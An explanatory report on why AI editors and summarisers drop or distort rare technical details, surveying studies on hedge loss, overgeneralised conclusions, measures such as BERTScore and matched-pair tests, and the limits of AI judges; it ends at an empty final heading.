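# Why AI editors lose rare technical detail, and how models can be trained to keep it

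## What does it mean to say that an AI editor erases rare detail?

Large language models produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Many people now use them as editors, to summarise reports, polish manuscripts, translate letters, transcribe recordings or repair programs. In each job, the user supplies a source and expects the output to agree with it. Researchers call this agreement faithfulness. It differs from truth, because silently correcting a mistake in the source makes the output truer but less faithful.

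An edit can keep the gist of its source and still lose details. Saying that an AI editor erases rare detail means that it loses unusual details more often than ordinary ones, and that it loses them because they are unusual. The model would not have predicted them, so it writes something more predictable.

### Omission, substitution and broadening

Suppose a laboratory protocol includes the line "Hold at 37.4 °C for 11 minutes in 0.3 M trehalose, not sucrose." Trehalose is a sugar, sucrose is table sugar, and 0.3 M means 0.3 moles per litre. Now suppose a model rewrites the line as "Incubate at 37 °C for about 10 minutes in a sugar solution."

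| Source | Edited line | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 37.4 °C | 37 °C | Substitution |
| 11 minutes | about 10 minutes | Substitution, and broadening through "about" |
| 0.3 M | (nothing) | Omission |
| trehalose | a sugar solution | Broadening |
| not sucrose | (nothing) | Omission |

An editor can lose a detail through omission, which leaves it out, substitution, which replaces it with a different and usually more common one, or broadening, which removes a claim's limits on scope, precision or certainty. The edited line reads well, and a careless reviewer could defend most of it phrase by phrase, since 37.4 rounds to 37 and trehalose is a sugar. But a technician who follows it may well use table sugar, which the original forbids. The retention rate, the share of chosen source details that appear correctly in the output, is zero out of five.

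Real edits show the same kinds of damage. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite abstracts from the journal PNAS. Two readers then compared 80 of the rewrites, half by GPT-5 and half by Llama 4 Maverick, with the originals. One rewrite omitted the method name "Amino acid-coded mass tagging (AACT)", another changed a finding about Eurasians as a whole to one about "Europeans and East Asians", and a third dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase. The readers' notes show that these changes occur, but not how often.

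Dropping a hedge counts as broadening, because "may cause" and "causes" are different claims even when every noun survives. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. When Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report, it attributed the finding to the disease without the hedge. Across five models asked to paraphrase single sentences of scientific findings, 50.6% of outputs changed the expressed certainty and 26.7% raised it, and only those that raised it count as broadening. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the outputs. It tracked the human consensus better than the average individual annotator did, but the figures are rough because the annotators agreed only weakly among themselves.

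### Probability with and without the source

What makes a detail "rare" for a language model? Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given everything before it. Surprisal turns that probability into a score in bits:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A word with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, and a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a surprisal of 13.3 bits. Each additional bit halves the probability. When a word spans several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, and its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals.

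An AI editor gives a piece of content one probability before it takes the source into account, called the prior, and another once the source is part of the input. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in a protocol of this sort the prior is 1 in 100 for "sucrose" and 1 in 10,000 for "trehalose". With the source in its input, a model that copies well might give the correct word a probability of 0.9, which is 0.15 bits of surprisal. The source has to remove about 6.5 bits of surprisal to bring "sucrose" to that level, and about 13.1 bits for "trehalose". Low-prior content is correct source content, like "trehalose" here, that the model would have given a low probability without the source.

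Rarity in this sense depends on the setting. A reading of 37.4 °C is ordinary on a fever chart but odd in an incubation protocol. Low-prior content can also be made of common words. "Not" is one of the most common words in English, but few protocols would continue with "not sucrose" at that point.

A procedure called decoding chooses tokens using the model's probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) pictures the candidate tokens as pieces of a line, each as long as its probability. Sampling is like throwing a dart at the line and choosing the token whose piece it hits, whereas greedy decoding always chooses the longest piece. A low temperature setting stretches the long pieces, and a high one evens out the lengths. Top-k and top-p sampling cut off the shortest pieces before the throw. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence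 in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) notes that temperature changes how widely decoding explores the existing probabilities, not what the model has learned.

Greedy decoding keeps a rare word if the source has made it the model's most probable choice, but loses it if it ranks just behind another word. Suppose the correct word is "trehalose" and, with the source in view, the model gives it a probability of 0.6, "sucrose" 0.3 and "sugar" 0.1. Greedy decoding then writes "trehalose" every time, whereas sampling at temperature 1 loses it in four runs out of ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "trehalose" to 0.78. If "sucrose" instead has a probability of 0.5 and "trehalose" 0.4, greedy decoding gets the word wrong every time, while sampling at temperature 1 still gets it right in four runs out of ten.

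### Where the probabilities come from

Developers shape these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a base model. Much of the prior comes from this stage, because a sugar that appears often in the training text becomes a likely continuation. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model, still one token at a time, on examples of the desired behaviour, such as good answers to questions.

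In preference training, people compare two whole responses and pick the better one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those choices, then adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and learns directly from the compared pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify.

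Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward scores a model's output with a test, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes, instead of relying on a judge's taste. This could matter a good deal for rare detail, because a test that depends on a constant will fail if the model rounds it, while a person comparing two fluent abstracts may never notice a missing concentration.

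Not every model goes through every stage. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work with checkable rewards. Anyone who attributes a model's behavior to preference training therefore needs to show that the model had it.

### Hallucination, sameness and requested compression

Complaints about AI editing tend to run together several problems that need different tests.

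Hallucination usually means false statements in a model's output. In an editing task, it typically adds content, as when one of the PNAS rewrites described a titration procedure that the original never mentioned, whereas erasure removes content. Substitution does both, since "37 °C" adds a wrong temperature and removes the right one. A checker who compares each statement in the edited protocol line with the source will catch the wrong temperature but miss the absent "0.3 M", because the edited line contains no statement about concentration to check.

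Loss of variety is a property of many outputs taken together. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI revisions of argumentative essays by converting each text into a numerical representation of its meaning. Human revisions shifted these representations slightly and in various directions, while revisions by all three models tested shifted them further and in a shared direction. This is good evidence of convergence, but it doesn't show whether any particular fact disappeared, since edited protocols could all sound the same and each still keep its own temperature.

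AI editing can also change a text's style much more than its content. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) found that heavy AI rewriting made a program that identifies authors 66.5 percentage points less accurate on blog posts and 52.5 points less accurate on Enron emails, although the rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026), for each 10% of tokens changed when polishing messages, the retention of toxicity fell by 9.7 points and that of politeness by 7.8, while the retention of topic and sentiment fell by less than one point.

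These results are evidence against any sweeping claim that AI polishing destroys content. They are much weaker evidence about technical detail, because an edit can keep the topic of a sentence and still lose its detail, as happened with the protocol line.

Users also ask for some loss when they request a summary, which has to leave things out, or plain language, which has to give up some precision. Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *InfoLossQA*, call information loss inherent to simplification for this reason. They had GPT-4 simplify 104 abstracts of medical trials and asked trained annotators to write questions about the lost information a patient might want. Of the 1,000 questions, 74.1% concerned oversimplification, which is close to what this report calls broadening, and 25.9% concerned deletion. In one abstract, an improvement in "brachial artery endothelial function" became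 better "arm function".

Whether that is a fault depends partly on the reader. The annotators often disagreed about which exact words were affected, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, "arm function" is hard to justify as plain language, because "how well the main artery in the arm widens" would also have been plain and would have kept the claim about the artery.

A rewrite's length does not indicate whether it has kept the original's details. In Nakajima and Mizuno's full set of 91,953 rewrites, 63.7% were longer than their originals, yet the average share of numerals that reappeared ranged from only 0.75 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.90 for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model of August 2026. These averages overstate retention because an abstract with no numerals counts as perfect retention, and about a third of the abstracts have none. Without those abstracts, the range is roughly 0.63 to 0.86. However,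 a strict matching rule understates retention by counting 0.37 rewritten as 37% as a loss. For names and other capitalised terms, GPT-5.6 Terra, released in June 2026, had the lowest average retention of all 23 versions, at 0.70.

The prompts explain some of this. Each model had to compress the abstract into bullet points, then expand them into a new abstract of at most 250 words for a general reader. Details could be lost in the compression step, and the model could not recover them afterward. The count also treats round and unusual numbers equally, so it shows that detail was lost but not that rarity caused the loss. Showing that would require comparing typical and unusual details in otherwise identical sources.

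### Three hypotheses

Three plausible claims about the erasure are best treated as hypotheses: that greedy decoding causes it by always choosing the most likely word, that preference training causes it by rewarding familiar phrasing, and that a fall in vocabulary diversity measures it. None of these follows from the fact that details disappear.

Greedy decoding cannot be the whole cause. Nakajima and Mizuno sampled all their rewrites at temperature 1.0, the only temperature the GPT-5 series accepted. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k settings, so users cannot switch to greedy decoding through these settings. But greedy decoding can worsen the problem. When Belem and colleagues reran their rewriting tasks with it, certainty distortion rose by 9 to 20% across models, mostly through stronger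 claims. We would expect this if the stronger wording was often already the most probable.

Whether preference training contributes to the loss is less settled. Belem and colleagues name it as a possible cause of lost hedges but did not test it. Lambert reports that raters often like longer, more complete answers and that models trained on their choices grow more verbose, which might even help preserve detail. However, the PNAS rewrites that were longer than the originals show that added length doesn't guarantee detail.

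Vocabulary diversity looks like the weakest of the three. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that all nine recent models they examined, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5, used more low-frequency word sequences than human writers did. The models were writing their own text, not editing someone else's, so edits could still narrow vocabulary. But the finding is evidence against the assumption that model prose always drifts towards common wording.

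Vocabulary diversity does not reliably measure how much information an edit loses. An editor who replaces three synonyms for "measure" with one reduces diversity but may lose no information. Replacing "trehalose" with "a saccharide milieu" adds rare words but no longer identifies the sugar. Changing 11 minutes to 10 makes the duration wrong without changing the vocabulary count.

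## How can the loss be measured and told apart from good editing?

A good measure of how well an editor keeps detail should fall when the editor changes "37.4 °C" to "37 °C" and stay the same when the editor only reorders the sentence. Most of the common measures fail at least one of these requirements. The weakest describe a text as a whole, while the strongest involve changing one detail in the source and checking whether the changed detail is still there after the edit.

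### Statistics on whole texts

Vocabulary diversity can miss the loss, because it can stay the same even when every measurement in a protocol becomes incorrect. Average surprisal per word looks more promising, because content that a model considers unlikely has high surprisal by definition. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human texts with AI rewrites and found that the rewrites generally had lower mean surprisal, as we would expect if models erase unusual content. But the reduction tended to be smaller the more a rewrite shortened its original.

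*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of text compression, suggests why average surprisal may not reveal lost detail. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, rewrote solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as it could. The results were 3.6 times shorter but held nearly twice as much information per character, because the cuts removed predictable phrases such as "Let us consider". A summary could therefore drop half of its source's measurements and still have a higher average surprisal than the source.

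Embedding similarity compares numerical representations of two texts' meanings, and the score approaches 1 as they become more alike. When Nakajima and Mizuno scored their PNAS rewrites this way, the averages ranged from 0.899 for GPT-5 to 0.946 for Muse-Glimmer and Qwen2.5, while random pairs of different abstracts averaged 0.109. All the models' rewrites look faithful on this scale, even those by GPT-5.6 Terra, which lost the most names and technical terms, because the score mostly reflects whether a rewrite is about the same study.

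BERTScore makes a finer comparison, matching each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, taking context into account, and averaging the similarities. One wrong token among two hundred barely changes that average, especially if it replaces one number with another. *FinNuE* (2025) tested BERTScore on financial statements that differed only in their figures. Even in a simplified version of the test, BERTScore failed in nearly 8% of cases to rank the statement with the closest number above the one with the most distant number.

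A text can also score well when its meaning is reversed. In *MedMeta* (2026), medical conclusions that models wrote from deliberately negated evidence scored 0.840 to 0.845, while conclusions from the correct evidence scored 0.835 to 0.855. *MindCopilot* (2026) gives a case in which BERTScore stayed high although two sentences reversed cause and effect. In one, an improvement enabled larger models, and in the other, larger models caused the improvement.

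BERTScore can stay fairly high even when a text has lost nearly all its facts. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) deleted up to 90% of the characters in BBC news texts and had Gemini models reconstruct them. The experiment is a useful test of the measure, though it didn't involve editing, because the experimenters controlled how much information was removed. With 10% of the characters left, human annotators found that 3% of the facts had survived, yet BERTScore was near 0.84.

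BERTScore rose with the share of preserved facts across the 54 reconstructions that people graded (rank correlation 0.78), so it has some use for ranking, but its absolute level means very little. Under one of the deletion rules, BERTScore was 0.84 when only 19% of named entities (people, places, organisations and the like) survived. In an older study, *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025), Mistral-7B reconstructed texts from heavily compressed prompts. The average BERTScore was only 0.66, but 28% of entities survived, so no single cut-off could have separated good preservation from bad in both studies. Generic measures also poorly track the domain-specific scores of DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of repeated AI edits.

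### Counting specific words, numbers and names

A more direct approach is to count the specifics. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) defined specific language as names of people and organisations, locations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations. They asked seven inexpensive models to count such words in 1,946 transcripts of earnings calls and divide each count by the transcript's length. There was one model each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

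The models' rankings of the transcripts correlated at only 0.23 on average, against 0.85 for sentiment, even though the task sounds mechanical. Differences between the transcripts explained just 4% of the variation in the scores, and the choice of model mattered far more. Newer frontier models disagreed less across the study's measures, though a substantial gap remained.

A program that counts specific words by fixed rules would remove the disagreement, but it would still miss some changed or lost details. Changing "11 minutes" to "10 minutes" leaves the count the same, and cutting filler raises the share of specific words even if a few of them are cut too.

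Recall is better, because it checks for the source's own items:

recall = source items that reappear in the output ÷ all source items

The result depends heavily on what counts as an item. Under Nakajima and Mizuno's rules, the trehalose protocol line from the previous section contains three numerals (37.4, 11 and 0.3). None of them reappears in the edited line, so numeral recall is zero. Their measure for names and technical terms counts only capitalised words of at least three characters, excluding words capitalised only because they open a sentence. "Trehalose" and "sucrose" are lower-case, so the line contains no terms by this measure. Like an abstract without numerals, it scores a perfect 1, even though the edit lost both sugars.

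Recall also doesn't measure where an item ends up. If a rewrite swaps the response rates of the treated and control groups, both numbers are still present, so recall is perfect.

Recall is more informative when paired with the unsupported-entity rate, the share of entities in the output that have no match in the source. If recall falls and the unsupported-entity rate rises, the editor is probably substituting entities, but if only recall falls, it is probably omitting them. Zou and colleagues had people check the 54 reconstructions, and only 4 contained a confirmed invention. Most unsupported entities were distorted versions of real ones, as substitution would produce.

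Entity recall can also reverse a ranking. When half the characters were deleted, the deletion rule that scored best on BERTScore had the lowest entity recall of the three main word-level rules, at 65% compared with 72% and 76% for the other two.

### Grading fact by fact

Fact-by-fact grading uses a reader instead of string matching. Someone first lists facts from the source without seeing any output. A rater then compares the source with the output, marks each fact as preserved, distorted (present, but with a wrong name, number or relation) or missing, and flags any invented claims. In the edited protocol line, a rater would mark the temperature, the duration and the sugar as distorted, and the concentration and the warning against sucrose as missing.

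Zou and colleagues used three to five facts per text. Four annotators, three of whom also wrote the paper, made 1,062 judgments without knowing which deletion rule or rate had produced each text. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.40 to 0.59 when facts were labeled preserved, distorted or missing, and 0.49 to 0.79 for preserved versus not preserved. Most disagreements were over whether a fact was distorted or missing, so the overall survival rate from such a study is more trustworthy than its split between those two labels.

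Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then graded about 25,000 facts each. On the texts that people had also graded, each model agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The two models agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.82 on the full set, but this could be due to similar grading tendencies as much as accuracy.

The weak point is the list of facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted it for most texts, and a model that tends to lose unusual details when editing may also leave them off the list. Nobody would then notice that they were missing from the output. A safer method for studying rare detail would be to build the list by rule, for example by taking every number, unit, named substance, negation and hedge.

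Hedges need more care, because a rater can easily mark "X causes Y" as preserving "X may cause Y". Belem and colleagues showed their judge the original and the rewrite without labels, asked it to rate on a five-point scale which expressed more certainty, and repeated the question with the order reversed. If the judge chose a different text each time, they counted a tie. Older classifiers that scored each text alone did worse. They gave almost everything a high certainty score and missed shifts the researchers had deliberately introduced. With the paired method, the share of outputs that changed certainty ranged from 30.0% for GPT-5.4 nano to 49.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over four rewriting tasks.

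### Retention rate by surprisal band

None of these measures separates unusual details from ordinary ones. To do that, a researcher can sort the details by surprisal and calculate the retention rate within each band:

retention in a band = details in the band that appear correctly in the output ÷ all chosen details in the band

To estimate a detail's prior probability, the researcher gives a model the preceding text, with any earlier mention of the detail masked, and adds up the surprisal of the detail's tokens. Ideally this is the model that does the editing, but if its developer does not reveal probabilities, the researcher has to use an open model instead. The researcher then grades each detail in the edited text as usual.

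Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model keeps 97% of details with surprisal below 5 bits, 93% of those between 5 and 10 bits, and 81% of those above 10 bits. We would expect this decline if the model erases rare detail, but it isn't proof, because high-surprisal details differ from low-surprisal ones in other ways.

- **Length:** A long chemical name spans more tokens, so it tends to collect more bits, and it may also be harder to copy.
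- **Position:** Details near the start of a text have less context to make them predictable, and an editor may treat openings differently from later paragraphs.
- **Importance:** This can push either way. An unexpected result is often the whole point of a paper, while a supplier's catalogue number is hard to predict and easy to do without.

A statistical model can adjust for these differences only as far as someone has measured them, and importance is especially hard to measure.

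### The matched-pair test

Linguists handle this problem more neatly with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. Marvin and Linzen introduced them for evaluating language models in 2018, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences. A later benchmark, BLiMP, contains 67,000 such pairs.

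In a matched-pair test, the researcher prepares two copies of a source that are identical except for one detail, such as "10 minutes" in one and "11 minutes" in the other. The model edits each copy in a separate session, with the same prompt and settings. The researcher then checks whether each edited copy has the correct detail.

Suppose 200 pairs give these invented results:

| | Unusual detail kept | Unusual detail lost | Total |
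|---|---|---|---|
| Typical detail kept | 164 | 28 | 192 |
| Typical detail lost | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The model kept 96% of the typical details and 84% of the unusual ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. It therefore lost unusual details four times as often as typical ones (16% versus 4%).

The uncertainty comes from the pairs in which only one detail survived, of which there are 28 in one direction and 4 in the other:

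standard error = √(28 + 4 − (28 − 4)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.027

The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.7 to 17.3 points. If typicality made no difference, each of the 32 pairs would be a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 28 to 4 would occur about 2 times in 100,000 (McNemar's exact test).

Treating the two sets of outputs as unrelated would give a similar interval, 6.2 to 17.8 points, so pairing adds little precision here. But it controls for importance, position and length, so these can't explain the gap. Both details are two characters long and sit in the same sentence, at the same point in the document, and a reader of the protocol needs the duration equally in either version. Recall and banded retention compare different details in different places, so they can't rule out these explanations, however large the sample.

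The test also detects lucky guesses. A model that always wrote "10 minutes", regardless of the source, would keep every typical duration but no unusual ones. Ordinary recall would count the typical ones as correctly copied.

One way to spoil the control is to make every pair by swapping an unusual detail into a real document. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared sentences from books with copies that replaced one word with a near-synonym. Language models assigned a higher probability to the original in 92 to 100% of pairs, by a median of about 0.6 bits per token, because the original word fitted the sentence better. If every unusual detail is a swap, the test therefore partly measures awkward wording. To correct for this, half of the pairs can start from sources whose original detail is the unusual one, with the typical one swapped in. A gap caused by typicality should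 appear in both halves.

Both details should also be related to the subject. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones, and varied a word's typicality separately from its relation to the topic. Models did worse when the possible event was atypical, and their performance dropped drastically when the impossible word was related to the topic. Typicality and relatedness both affect the probabilities, so a test of typicality has to hold relatedness constant. "Trehalose" and "sucrose" both belong in a laboratory protocol, but "gravel" would be unusual because it is unrelated to the topic.

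Importance is the hardest to hold constant, since being unusual can make a detail matter more. A good summariser should keep a temperature in a patient's notes more often when it is 41.2 °C, which is an emergency, than when it is 37.0 °C. That difference could hide a real bias against unusual content. Researchers can ask readers to rate the importance of the detail in both versions beforehand and discard pairs whose ratings differ. Running each version several times would also help, because a single sampled output is noisy.

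### Can AI judges do the grading?

People can grade 400 outputs, but not the 91,953 rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, so researchers often use a second language model as a judge. Two studies from late 2026 planted known errors to see which ones these judges catch.

In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one commitment in each of 80 short passages: 40 changes were of modality (such as "may" to "will"), 29 of frequency or quantity, and 11 of precision. In one passage, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent water". Judges compared each altered passage with the original and decided whether it preserved the meaning. In the first condition, the planted change was the only difference. In the second, Gemma 4 31B had also reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. The third used the same rewrites but gave the judges a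 short checklist that included qualifications, negation, frequency and scope.

Every approval of an altered passage was a mistake. The table shows mistaken approvals out of all usable verdicts.

| Judge | Change alone | Inside a rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
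| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

On passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewording the surrounding text raised false approval by 23.3 points for GLM, about 35 for both Gemma and Qwen, and 60.0 for DeepSeek. The checklist cut it by 24.0 points for GLM and 76.0 for DeepSeek, with the other two models in between. No passage moved in the opposite direction in either comparison.

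The judges sometimes detected the change but still approved it. DeepSeek rejected an edit from "often" to "always" when it stood alone, then approved it inside a rewrite, describing it as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". In that case, a stricter standard was enough to fix the verdict, which may be why a checklist helps so much.

A review of 24 rewrites found another possible change of meaning in 20, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole rewriting step, not just rewording. Any such change gave the judges more reason to reject the passage, so it hardly excuses them for accepting it. A bigger limitation is that the acceptable versions in the test changed only a heading, so we don't know how often the checklist would make a judge reject a sound paraphrase. All four judges are also small or fast models, and stronger ones may do better.

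Kaliutau's planted changes all left a word on the page for the judge to find, which an omission does not. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a clean note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact that the consultation had established, and in 202 it contained an added or altered statement. The judge read one note at a time, along with the consultation transcript.

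The researchers tested eight designs for a judge built on one GPT-family model. They varied whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. They measured how often the flawed note scored below its clean version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. This rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When they reran two of the designs with a Gemini-family judge, the rate was again higher for additions and alterations (about 0.95) than for omissions (0.55 to 0.68).

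Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one. A multi-step version flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes. A single prompt that carried out the same steps, with room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes. Both methods failed when the note restated the missing fact somewhere else.

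The eight designs may have missed some omissions because they ran without extended reasoning. When reasoning was turned on for one existing prompt, its score on omissions rose from 0.546 to 0.669.

Studies of erasure should ask a judge about specific details, not whether an edit is faithful. A question like "Does this text give the concentration as 0.3 M?" is much easier to answer. A matched-pair test needs only such questions, because the researcher already knows which detail to look for.

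### Which details ought to survive?

In polishing, translation, transcription and repair, everything should survive unless the user asked for a change. For code, excess edit distance counts the changes that a repair did not need. Grading rules should accept equivalent forms, such as 37% for 0.37, but should not accept 37 for 37.4 unless the user asked for round numbers.

Loss is harder to measure in summaries, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Even a summary written by an expert is a flawed answer key, because experts lose details too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinicians' reference notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection, where missing facts were the most common kind, and 7.1 in the other. Grading a model against such notes would penalise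 it for keeping details that the clinician had dropped.

The list of required details therefore has to come from the source, and someone has to decide which ones matter. Models are unreliable at this without clear instructions. Two frontier models that graded the importance of the same clinical details agreed at a kappa of 0.177. With a written rubric, agreement reached 0.662, but that comparison used a different pair of models and more details, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. Clinicians who applied the rubric to 32 findings matched its existing grades exactly on 25 and differed by one grade on the other seven.

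For technical text, a reasonable criterion is whether someone acting on the summary could go wrong without the detail. "Not sucrose" clearly meets it. The supplier of the trehalose probably doesn't, unless the sugar's purity affects the result. The people who will use the summary are best placed to decide which details meet it, and they should decide before seeing any output, or they may excuse whatever the model dropped.

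Matched pairs, which are identical except that one has a typical detail and the other a rare one, help separate this loss from good editing. If a summary has no room for the incubation time, it should drop "10 minutes" as readily as "11 minutes", so legitimate cutting lowers both retention rates without favouring either. But if the model keeps the typical detail only 5% of the time, the gap between the rates can't exceed 5 points, however biased the model is against rare details. The test therefore works best on details that the summary usually keeps when they are ordinary.

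Retention also can't measure good editing on its own, because a model that returns the source unchanged scores 100%. Researchers need to report both retention and whether the edit achieved its purpose, such as meeting a summary's length limit, correcting grammatical errors, or making a broken program run.

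## What do AI summaries leave out or make too general?

In a summary, an overly broad claim is easier to judge than a missing detail. "The drug lowered blood pressure" describes the result of a trial, while "The drug lowers blood pressure" is a claim about anyone who might take the drug. The two sentences are almost the same length, so lack of space can't explain why a summary would change the first to the second.

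### Broader conclusions in science summaries

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and checked whether their conclusions were broader than those in the source texts. The sources were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, plus 100 full medical articles.

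Two coders read the claims about results in each text. They marked the text as generalised if it contained at least one of the following:

- a generic, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no "many" or "75%" to limit it, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- any other result in the present tense, since the past tense ties a result to the people studied
- a recommendation, such as advice to use a therapy, where a description would only report that patients benefited

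They marked all the other texts as restricted. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from a model, independently coded 100 of the texts. Agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 to 0.95).

According to one abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That sentence leaves out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds a claim of safety that is not in the original conclusion.

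The rates that Peters and Chin-Yee report for each model are net figures. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked to summarise them, 65 of its 100 summaries contained one. It had broadened 48 restricted abstracts and narrowed 3 generalised ones, for a net rate of 45%. The table gives the net rate on these abstracts for each model and prompt, in percent. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

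| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |

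The three worst models broadened 26 to 73% of the abstracts, depending on the prompt. The highest rate was Llama 3.3's, which broadened 73 of the 80 abstracts that it could have, since the other 20 were already broad.

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to generalise. When the prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because someone told them not to. Summary length may instead explain the result. A summary counts as generalised if any one of its claims is, so if the request produced longer summaries, they had more chances to qualify. The statistical analysis adjusted for temperature, prompt and round of testing, but not for length. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share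 of generalised summaries fell from 11% to 4%.

### Do people do better?

Human writers overstate research too, so the researchers compared 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with human summaries of the same 100 full articles. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new studies for other experts. These summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

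If half of the human summaries contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 83% of the AI summaries did. That is less than twice as many, so the common paraphrase "five times more likely" is wrong if it means five times as many summaries. The 4.85 is also a pooled figure, and the ratio varied widely between models. The study's regression coefficients convert to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, accessed through its API, and about 29 for DeepSeek.

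Experts writing for other experts are a high standard to compare models against. University press offices have reasons to make a study sound important, so their summaries might not beat the models' by nearly as much.

### Are newer models worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to do worse. Meta's two models are the best evidence for this, because the researchers tested both through an API at temperature 0.7. On a plain request, the net rate rose from 31% for Llama 2 to 69% for Llama 3.3.

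The trend is less steady for OpenAI, whose rate rose from 14% to 30% to 45% across three models, then fell to 21% for ChatGPT-4.5. These models are also harder to compare because broadening was much rarer at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and the researchers used the two newest models through the chat website, which does not show its temperature. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in any version, though its net rate on the medical abstracts rose from −1% to 20%.

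All ten models are now old, and there seems to be no published rerun on 2026 models, so the rates describe models from early 2025 and before. More recent evidence comes from related tasks. Belem and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano and other small models often change the certainty of a claim when they rewrite it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) looked at how laypeople, scientists and models interpret generic claims, and found that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge or scientific consensus. A model that judges a claim this way might well leave out the limits that a particular study placed on it, but the experiment did not test summarising.

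### What the broadening score can't show

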